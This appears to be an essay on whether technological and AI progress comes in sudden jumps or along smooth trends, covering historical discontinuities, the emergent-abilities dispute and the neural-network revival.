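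The jump from chemical explosives to nuclear weapons came mainly from new physics. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons release the far greater energy inside the nucleus. Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold is the nuclear chain reaction. As Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, his analogy concerns how quickly a single pile of uranium goes from inert to active, not how much better one generation of weapons was than the last. The history of explosives therefore lends little support to his claim about what happens when the last piece of a system is added.

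Heavy spending also contributed, since the Manhattan Project presumably cost far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists generally doubted a bomb was possible a few years before it was built, so nobody had considered the expense and declined. The United States began almost as soon as it realised that a bomb was feasible. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that physicists discovered the possibility only after it was already worth paying for. Had they understood fission decades earlier, when no country could afford the factories, people might have had a long warning.

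Early atomic bombs brought no clear jump in the cost of explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making one more bomb, or $111,000 including a share of the whole project. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb. AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most. That is plausible but not very reassuring here, because a chart of cost per ton would not have shown that one aircraft could now destroy a city with one bomb.

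### Planes, missiles and thresholds

Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in June 1919. Their modified bomber averaged 106 knots, around four times the liners' record. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019), the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend.

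Aeroplane speeds had not jumped in the way the Atlantic record did. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been at most about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing needs a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time planes could fly that far, they had been getting faster for sixteen years, so the first non-stop crossing added all of that improvement to the record at once.

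A threshold can make a jump much larger, as in the earlier example of a newcomer that doubles every year. When the newcomer overtakes the established method in year seven, the best available score is about seven years ahead of the old trend. If nobody can use the newcomer until year ten, the best available score jumps from about 104 to 1,024, which is 47 years ahead of the old trend, even though both methods have stayed on their own trends.

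Missiles crossed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start fast enough to cover the whole distance. The shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The fastest aircraft in the same records had reached 288 knots. Any missile that could cross the Atlantic would therefore break the record by a huge margin, and the Soviet R-7 did so in August 1957 at about 10,000 knots. Grace notes that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than plane speeds could have forecast this.

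Such a forecast requires knowing where the threshold is. People knew the width of the Atlantic in 1919, and the speed a missile needs can be calculated with school physics. Nobody has a comparable figure for the thresholds in intelligence that Yudkowsky worries about, so watching the weaker method improve would give much less warning.

### The *Great Eastern*

When Isambard Kingdom Brunel's passenger ship the *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, she had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) finds that she was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. The researchers had no long record of ships in general, so they used the Royal Navy's largest warships for comparison, but three years before the launch the biggest ship in the world had been only slightly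 larger than those.

Warships had been growing by a rising percentage each year, however. If one plots 1/tonnage³ against time, the points fall along a fairly straight line that reaches zero in about 1869. This makes the trend a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a definite date, as Kremer's population equation does. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most about eleven years ahead of the trend in tonnage. The jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 in tonnage and 13 in weight.

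The smaller number is unreliable because the hyperbola behind it fits the years before 1860 well but soon failed. No ship exceeded this one's length until 1899. An exponential trend overstates the jump because it ignores the acceleration that was clearly under way. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the ship separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, puts the jump at about 40 years. He measured the ship by its length, which was not quite twice that of its predecessors, and counted how long rivals took to overtake it.

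Sempere had the same difficulty with the time it takes to travel round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend counting hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally. Here there is a reason to prefer the second figure, because a straight line through the hours would eventually predict negative travel times.

The *Great Eastern* is good evidence that one determined person can cause a very large jump. It was also a commercial failure. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected, and its holds never filled with cargo. It proved useful in 1866, when it laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable, another of the ten large jumps. That cable also depended heavily on one man, Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts to lay a cable across the Atlantic and kept raising money after the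 public had lost faith. Grace suggests that without him, fast transatlantic communication might have come years later.

Brunel's ship, the Great Eastern, had little effect on shipbuilding. Other builders did not follow his lead, and ordinary progress took about forty years to catch up. The Paris Gun was a similar case. This German weapon fired shells 42 kilometres high but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Armies could perhaps have built one earlier if they had seen any point in it. A jump can come from somebody paying for an extreme that nobody else wanted, in which case it is weak evidence of what the technology as a whole could do.

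### Famous inventions that stayed near the trend

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, is often credited with transforming the American South. The researchers estimate that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per worker per day, but the data are too poor for them to call the jump robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like far larger jumps, perhaps only because records of the machines between them have been lost. American cotton output grew as fast before Whitney's gin as after it.

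Penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its earlier trend. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. Doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin seems to have been much less unpleasant to take but not much better at curing patients.

Computer chess progressed even more smoothly. Between 1984 and 2018, the rating of the best program on a Swedish ranking list never jumped ten years ahead of its trend, though in 2008 it was an unusual four years ahead. AlexNet, the image-recognition program of 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in the share of images it mislabelled. That estimate is weak because the contest began in 2010, so the trend rests on only two years of earlier scores.

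These cases suggest that an invention's fame is poor evidence that it jumped ahead of its trend. It may be well known because it was the step in a long series of improvements that made the technology good enough for everyone to notice, or because it improved something the researchers did not measure, such as patients' willingness to finish their treatment.

### Jumps that come with a change of speed

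The printing press produced no robust jump in either the number of books or their price, but soon after it appeared, book production in Western Europe began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. The ceramic superconductor of 1987 brought a jump in the record temperature for superconductivity, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

Grace counted 15 trends with at least one fairly sharp change of speed, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. If the link is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow. She called this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

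Part of the link probably comes from how the researchers measured jumps. When a trend sped up, they usually waited for a third point before starting a new trend, so they compared the first fast points with the old, slow rate. If a record gains 1 unit a year and then begins to gain 20, the first fast year contains 20 years of progress at the old rate. The method counts this as a 19-year jump, although only the speed has changed. This effect could easily explain some of the smaller jumps, but it cannot explain the superconductor's 140-year jump, because one year at its new speed would produce a jump of only about 13 years.

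### Trends chosen because they might jump

The researchers picked trends in which somebody already suspected a jump, so Grace treats the 32 percent figure as at best an upper bound on the chance that a randomly chosen technology will jump. Even that bound is rough, because the researchers studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

The jumps were also more common in some kinds of measure than in others. The researchers separated features, which are useful but not the main point of a product (such as a ship's size), from performance, which is roughly what the product is for (such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day). They also separated products from technical measures such as the brightness of a light source.

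| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

This pattern fits Christiano's argument that competition removes jumps where people are trying hardest. The transatlantic record fits it too. Shipping companies competed from 1841 to 1909 for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, and the largest jump in that period was ten years. But six performance trends are a small sample, and the researchers may have picked so many product features because those seemed likely to show jumps.

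Some academics doubt that real jumps exist. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, wrote that no known results show statistically reliable jumps in performance. They argued that a few missing records can make steady progress in a fast-moving field look abrupt. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) likewise cites many studies in which individual technologies improve exponentially over the long run.

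Missing records may well explain the apparent jump in early cotton gins, but not the jump made by the atomic bomb. Park and Magee and AI Impacts disagree mostly about what to plot. Park and Magee define a technology as a set of devices that do one job using one body of knowledge. By that definition, ships and aeroplanes are separate technologies, as are chemical and nuclear explosives, and each can improve smoothly. AI Impacts tracked the best performance at a job, whichever technology achieved it, and several of the largest jumps it found came when one technology replaced another. People who want to know how soon a bomb or a message can cross the ocean need the kind of graph AI Impacts used.

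Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged that 19 had probably jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the technologies. He hadn't measured the jumps, so he adjusted for AI Impacts' stricter standard by assuming that a third of the big ones would meet it. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, a quarter of the AI Impacts figure.

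The correction was a guess, though a small check supports it. AI Impacts had studied seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere thought had plausibly made a big jump, and found large robust jumps in three. If the same share held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10 percent, would have made such a jump. Sempere also admitted that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them.

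A chance of 8 or 10 percent covers a technology's whole history, but forecasters usually care about a particular decade. Excluding printing, Sempere found that the technologies that jumped did so an average of 88 years after they began, or after 1750 if they were older. That suggests roughly a 1 percent chance per year for a technology that will jump at some point, and about 0.1 percent per year for one picked at random. For AI, he raised the chance of a large robust jump to 30 percent, with a yearly chance of perhaps 2 percent if the jump is going to happen, but said he had no principled method for doing so. He added that such rates might apply only while humans do the research.

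## How separate discoveries add up to a smooth curve

Many measures of AI progress have risen at similar rates from one year to the next, even though the field has produced only a few ideas that nearly everyone adopted. Irregular advances can add up to a steady trend in several ways, some of which are more likely to last than others. Part of the regularity may also come from how people measure progress.

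### Averaging

Advances that make training more efficient multiply together, so it is easiest to add up their logarithms. Suppose progress over some period is the sum of *N* independent gains, each with average size *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual measure of how far values scatter around their average. The total averages *N* × *m*. For independent quantities the squares of the standard deviations add, so the standard deviation of the total is only √*N* × *s*. Dividing one by the other gives

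relative scatter of the total = (*s* / *m*) / √*N*.

If *s* equals *m*, the scatter is 100 percent for a single gain, 50 percent for the sum of four gains, and 10 percent for the sum of a hundred, because lucky and unlucky results increasingly cancel out. The same rule holds if the gains have a fixed size but arrive at random, so that their number varies.

The gains in AI differ greatly in size. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei (2025) wrote that leading AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs, often find improvements that cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes by a factor of 2, and occasionally by a factor of 10. He guessed that together these were improving efficiency about fourfold a year. He gave no numerical frequencies, so those in this table are invented.

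| Size of gain | Average number in ten years | Combined effect | Share of progress (in logarithms) | Share of the squared scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 30 | 237 times | 40% | 7% |
| 2 times | 5 | 32 times | 26% | 17% |
| 10 times | 2 | 100 times | 34% | 76% |

Together these gains come to about 3.9-fold a year. If they arrive at random, the scatter is 87 percent of the average over one year but 28 percent over a decade. The same decade of progress would take about 74 gains if each were 1.2-fold, with a scatter of 12 percent, or about six if each were tenfold, with a scatter of 41 percent.

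The two tenfold gains therefore cause most of the uncertainty, although they supply only a third of the progress. About one decade in seven would have no tenfold gains, but with the usual number of smaller ones, efficiency would still improve 2.4-fold a year. Another one in seven would have four or more tenfold gains, and efficiency would improve at least 6.1-fold a year.

Averaging works even less well when one discovery dwarfs the others. If it supplies nine-tenths of the total gain, a thousand small discoveries hardly smooth the curve. This may matter for AI, since Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes perhaps 99 percent of past efficiency gains to methods that help only at large scale, chiefly the transformer.

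The gains also have to be independent. If many of them depend on the same new chips or the same funding, they arrive together. Suppose again that *s* equals *m*, but that every pair of gains has a correlation of 0.1. The scatter of a hundred gains is then 33 percent instead of 10 percent, and adding more gains cannot bring it below about 32 percent.

Charts make progress look even steadier because they usually plot a running total. Yearly gains of 2, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 2 and 1 look erratic, but their running totals are 2, 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 9 and 10, and a straight line accounts for 95 percent of the variation in those totals. A close fit to a running total is therefore much weaker evidence of a steady process than it appears to be.

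### Where the many gains might come from

An aircraft has thousands of parts, and engineers work on many of them at once, so they may improve the engine even when a new wing disappoints. Language models have a fairly uniform design, with few parts worth improving separately. The systems used to train them offer more to work on, including the chips, the software that spreads training across thousands of chips, and the many settings of a training run.

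Progress could also be smooth if people keep making small, frequent improvements to the same part. Having more researchers makes progress steadier, since each has a roughly independent chance of finding an improvement. The largest improvements may also tend to come early in a field's life, partly because there are more ways to stumble on them. This explanation seems the most plausible one for AI, but it assumes that future discoveries will be small, which is the point in dispute.

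Progress may instead follow something that changes slowly, such as how much the researchers in a field know. People learn at fairly stable rates, so a field's knowledge could grow steadily even while everyone is stuck on the same problem. Mathematics may have worked this way for much of its history. The idea is very hard to test because nobody has a measure of a field's knowledge that is separate from its progress.

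An advance that is on trend can look like a jump to people who do not know the trend. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, and shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell by about 17 percent. DeepSeek had built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a model it had trained cheaply. Amodei argued that at the usual pace, matching a year-old American model should have become three or four times cheaper. DeepSeek-V3 was also somewhat weaker, which he estimated would halve the cost again, so a model about eight times cheaper would have been on trend. Amodei had a stake in the argument because he was a competitor who wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, but anyone can check his arithmetic against the trend.

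### One S-curve after another

A single method usually follows an S-curve, but if a new method starts to improve as the old one slows, the combined record can look straight. In this invented example, methods A, B and C each eventually multiply performance by 100. Each follows an S-curve on a logarithmic axis, and their midpoints are four years apart. Each method's column shows how much of its effect it has had so far.

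| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 11 |
| 4 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 101 |
| 6 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 1,000 |
| 8 | 100% | 88% | 12% | 9,900 |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 92,000 |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 570,000 |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 990,000 |

From year 2 to year 10, performance grows almost exactly tenfold every two years. A forecaster who extended the line in year 8 would expect performance to reach 100 million by year 16. That forecast would be about a hundred times too high, because no fourth method arrives. Tracking the methods separately would help a little, but a fourth method that arrived on schedule would have had only 2 percent of its effect by year 10, so its absence would be easy to miss.

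The world airspeed record grew in roughly this way. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, it rose through three or four generations of engine, starting with propellers, and each generation improved until it reached its limits. The record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour for decades because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) applies this idea to METR's time horizons. It first fits a single S-curve to the 15 models that had led the field, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, was 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

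Then they split ability into a base model and the reasoning training that developers add to it:

time horizon = *c*₁ × base × (1 + *c*₂ × reasoning).

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, reasoning is zero for models without reasoning training, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants to estimate. Base and reasoning multiply because reasoning is of little use without a good base model. The fitted midpoint was 21 November 2024 for base models, soon after the first reasoning model appeared, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, improvement in base models was already slowing when reasoning took over and kept the overall curve looking exponential. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues concluded that exponential progress ends if breakthroughs stop, and they left others to judge whether another breakthrough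 as large as reasoning was likely.

They offered this as a plausible alternative and acknowledged that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them. They also fitted their single S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon. When errors are squared in minutes, a 10 percent error on a 160-minute horizon counts over a hundred times as much as a 50 percent error on a 3-minute one, so the fit depends almost entirely on a few recent models.

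The single S-curve's forecast soon proved too low. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 was released two months after the midpoint, and METR estimated its horizon at about 137 minutes. If the curve passes near that point, its ceiling is at most about four and a half hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, is about twelve hours. Astral Codex Ten compares the forecast to official projections of solar power, which predicted a levelling-off every year while installations kept growing. A later version of the paper, *Position*, nevertheless changed the title from a question to the statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

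The failure doesn't refute the conditional claim, since progress made of S-curves does need new ones. But the model leaves out a steady supply of small improvements. In the illustration based on Amodei's figures, progress is still 2.4-fold a year during a decade without a single tenfold discovery. So without another breakthrough as large as reasoning, AI progress might slow considerably but remain exponential.

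Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who cannot model the process at all should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, if rapid scaling began in 2019, then as of 2026 it has about an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two. The rule uses no information about AI, so almost any real evidence about the next method should outweigh it.

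### More effort for each doubling

A curve can also stay straight because people work harder to keep it straight. Moore's law began as a forecast, but the chip industry turned it into a target. From the early 1990s, American chipmakers drew up shared roadmaps, which later became international. These set out what each production step had to achieve, and by when, to keep chips improving on schedule. The roadmaps discouraged jumps as well as delays. A firm that made printing equipment for chips lost business by being late, but it gained little by being years early because its customers also needed matching materials and designs.

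In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it took to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing chip firms' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. A recent doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as one in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by about 7 percent a year, while the industry had added researchers at about the same rate. With the research staff of the early 1970s, a recent doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two. Some of the research served other aims, such as lower power use, so these estimates may overstate the decline in each researcher's contribution.

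A target cannot overcome every physical limit. The clock speeds of ordinary processors rose for decades but stalled in the mid-2000s, when faster chips became too hot. But where extra effort can offset growing difficulty, the curve can stay smooth even as progress gets harder, so one has to look at the inputs as well.

AI companies have strong reasons to keep increasing the inputs. Amodei says that when a discovery makes training cheaper, companies usually spend more, because the extra ability is worth so much to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over a hundred experts wrote for governments, warns that sustaining the same rate of improvement will require ever-larger investments. It puts the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If revenue disappoints and investors pull back, the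 curve could flatten even if researchers still have new ideas.

### Scores that make or hide jumps

Suppose a task has ten steps and a program must get all of them right. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task is *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
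| 98% | 82% | 36% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

As accuracy on each step rises from 80 to 90 percent, the success rate on the fifty-step task barely changes. It then climbs so quickly that it looks like a sudden breakthrough, even though errors on single steps have been getting steadily rarer throughout.

A pass mark can also make steady progress look like a jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of a model's size. If a benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds some threshold, its result goes from 0 to 1 at a single model size.

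Scoring can also hide a jump. A model far ahead of its rivals and one slightly ahead may both get full marks on an easy test. A leap from 0 to 100 percent on one benchmark raises a plain average of 41 benchmarks by only 2.4 points.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

These effects are central to a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10²² FLOPs, when scores rose sharply. LaMDA, a Google model, showed a similar rise only at 10²³ FLOPs.

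Another example was a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much training compute, so the problem had been scale rather than design.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained some of the leaps, because giving credit only for an exact answer could hide small improvements that compound. On six of the tasks, the probability that models gave to the right answer improved with size even while their scores stayed flat. But they did not think scoring explained every leap, because some also appeared on multiple-choice tests that required no long answer.

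Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) greatly strengthened the scoring explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They started from the same arithmetic as the ten-step task. If a model gets each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right with probability *p*, it gets an answer of *L* tokens entirely right with probability of about *p*^*L*. When they rescored GPT-3's sums by counting wrong tokens, the sudden leap became a gradual improvement. With many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance on the original score. The extra questions were needed because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

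"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that supplied many of the claimed examples of abilities emerging suddenly as models grow. More than 92 percent of these abilities appeared under two scores. One required an exact match, and the other gave a multiple-choice answer full marks or none. When LaMDA's multiple-choice answers were rescored with the Brier score, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth, its leaps disappeared. Choosing a harsh enough score also made an ability seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks.

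Later work found jumps that better scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two large multiple-choice exams at different points in training. Performance began to rise only once the training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when answers were scored by the Brier score or by the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also objected to the statistical test for emergence. Four models of increasing size that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall below the threshold used in 2023, although most people would call the last step a jump.

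Chance can also affect whether a model learns a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting state. On an addition task, the models fell into two groups, even when they were scored on a continuous scale based on each model's worst error on any token. If a larger model merely has a better chance of landing in the successful group, the average over many training runs can rise smoothly even though each run either succeeds or fails. A company that can afford only one very large run would see only one of those outcomes.

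*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) likewise found that individual abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, while overall loss fell smoothly. Altering a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use, could bring out an ability before it appeared naturally. This result is hard to explain as an effect of scoring, because the experiment changed the model itself.

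Averaging over many skills could explain why the loss falls smoothly even though abilities appear abruptly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns separate skills, each all at once, starting with those it needs most often. If the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², then after the network has learned *n* skills, the missing ones add up to a loss roughly proportional to 1/*n*, so learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to about a tenth. The thousandth skill reduces the loss by only a millionth as much as the first, which is too little to notice on the curve, but it might be the skill that matters for some dangerous task. The evidence from real language models is tentative but roughly fits the predicted pattern.

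By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concluded that the choice of score explains some reported leaps but not all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that particular abilities can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily, and that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable they are. One of its examples is adding large numbers, where performance jumped when people prompted models to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models, so no one could have predicted it from a chart of model size.

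A leap that comes from how a model is scored can still matter in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program that needs 50 correct steps to break into a computer fails if it gets only 49 right. The smoother score is better for forecasting what a model will be able to do, while the all-or-nothing score may be closer to what its users or victims experience.

### Choosing the axis

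Almost any rising curve becomes a straight line on a suitable axis. A logarithmic axis straightens steady percentage growth, and a square-root axis straightens the series 1, 4, 9, 16. For a less regular series, an analyst can space the marks on the axis so that each reading falls on the line. This works for any series that keeps rising, whatever caused the rise.

Rescaling an axis can straighten a curve, but it cannot turn a fall into a rise, and an axis that straightens one series will usually bend another. A straight line is therefore much better evidence of regularity if the analyst chose the axis before seeing the data, or had a separate reason for choosing it. Analysts have such a reason to use a logarithmic axis when gains multiply, as savings in compute do. But a logarithmic axis also makes jumps look smaller. On a chart that covers a millionfold increase, an overnight doubling takes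 up 5 percent of the height.

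## Was the revival of neural networks an accident?

Almost every AI trend since 2012 tracks neural networks, a family of methods that most researchers had given up on twice before then. If neural networks came back only because of an unlikely combination of people, chips and data, these trends could easily have started a decade later, however smooth they look now.

### Two winters and a separate decline

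In the late 1950s researchers began experimenting with neural networks that had a single layer of adjustable connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a proof that such networks cannot learn some simple rules, such as recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but nobody had an efficient way to train them. Most of the field worked on symbolic AI instead, in which programmers write down facts and logical rules.

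Funding for AI of every kind then ran short. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning review of the field for the British government, and support survived at only a few universities. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its open-ended AI funding at about the same time. Since both cuts came within a year or so, they suggest that disappointment with AI was general and not caused by Lighthill's review alone. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to jobs such as configuring computers. It collapsed again from about 1987, when these programs proved costly to maintain. People in the field call the two slumps AI winters.

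The second winter mainly hit symbolic AI, while neural networks were doing rather well. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's errors to find how each connection should change. The networks lost favour again later in the 1990s because they did badly on large, complex images. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in Understanding AI, describes them as a backwater by 2008, based on its writer's memory of his own computer science course.

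A few stubborn researchers and one profitable use kept neural network research going. Hinton passed through four institutions between 1976 and 1986 because he had trouble finding a place to pursue it. His former colleague Yann LeCun built a system that at one point read more than a tenth of all the cheques deposited in the United States. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland continued its work largely separately from Hinton's.

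### AlexNet's ingredients

The annual ImageNet contest gave each program five guesses at the main object in a photograph. The winners missed 28.2 percent of the time in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, built by Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, missed 15.3 percent of the time. The next best team missed 26.2 percent, no better than the 2011 winner.

AlexNet's design was close to that of LeCun's 1998 network. Both were convolutional networks, which scan an image for the same small patterns everywhere. LeCun's had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable numbers, and AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained AlexNet in under a week on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games.

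A graphics chip contains hundreds of simple processors, so it can draw many parts of a picture at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be divided up in the same way. Gamers had paid for this hardware, and in 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, software that let programmers use it for other calculations. According to Understanding AI, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, was thinking of work such as weather simulation, not neural networks. In 2009 Hinton told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards, then asked the company for a free one and was refused. Investors disliked the expense of CUDA, and downloads fell for three years after 2009.

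The labelled photographs came from Fei-Fei Li, who began ImageNet in 2007 as a new professor at Princeton. Few others were building big collections. "Prestige comes from building models," Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a student, told Princeton University. A mentor warned Li that she had taken the idea much too far. An office assignment helped her. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) describes how Li had an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who worked on the word database that gave ImageNet its categories. Li and a student calculated that labelling would take more than 18 years with the help they had planned. A new Amazon service for hiring people online to do small tasks cut this to two years. ImageNet grew to 14 million pictures, about 1.4 million of which went into the contest.

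Counting the ingredients that the revival needed can make it seem more improbable than it was. If the chips, the software and the pictures had each had an independent, even chance of being ready by 2012, all three would have been ready only one time in eight. But this calculation assumes that no ingredient could have been replaced. It also leaves out the slack in the timing, since the last ingredient to arrive sets the date. CUDA was six years old when AlexNet won, and might have come a year or two later without delaying the result.

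### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) named this kind of luck in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea held back for decades by unsuitable hardware. By her account, people invented backpropagation at least three times from 1963 onwards, and by 1989 LeCun had combined it with convolutional networks. But ordinary processors fetch numbers from memory through a narrow channel, which made the large matrix multiplications in neural networks very slow. Researchers were already calling for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s, but the parallel computers that companies then built mostly suited the programming languages of symbolic AI. Specialized neural network chips followed around 1990, but they had no consumer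 market to pay for improvements. Hooker calls the arrival of graphics chips a "hardware fluke".

The claim about timing is convincing, because much the same method failed on large images in the 1990s and won in 2012 with a thousand times as many adjustable numbers. The claim that the winner may be no better than the losers is much harder to support, because it requires a losing idea that would have won on different chips. Hooker suggests capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and terribly on graphics chips. This shows that graphics chips put capsule networks at a disadvantage, but not that they would win on other hardware, and Hooker accepts that such alternative histories are hard to model.

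Parallel chips were probably not a fluke either, even if video games were. After clock speeds stalled, chipmakers were adding more processors to each chip anyway. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a large network to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers repeated the task with a handful of graphics chips. Without gaming, large networks would have been far more expensive, and perhaps only a few rich companies could have afforded them.

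### Rivals with the same chips

Several groups had run neural networks on graphics chips before AlexNet. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng at Stanford used a graphics card to train networks that learn from unlabelled data. The card was between 10 and 72 times faster than a good ordinary processor, depending on the network. It could train a network with 100 million adjustable numbers in about a day instead of several weeks. The published examples they found at the time had fewer than 4 million.

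Schmidhuber's group came even closer. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used backpropagation to train convolutional networks on graphics cards that included the GTX 580, the model AlexNet would use. They got the best published results on three standard image tests, twenty months before AlexNet's win. They also cited two earlier convolutional networks that ran on graphics chips, one from 2006. Before CUDA arrived in 2007, programmers had to write any such calculation as a drawing task, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). CUDA made the work much easier, but the 2006 network shows that it wasn't essential.

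Later in 2011 the same group won a contest to recognise traffic signs. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's history of the field, reports that people misread 1.19 percent of the signs and that the winning system made about half as many errors. Schmidhuber has campaigned for years for his group to get more credit, but the results of these controlled competitions are not in dispute.

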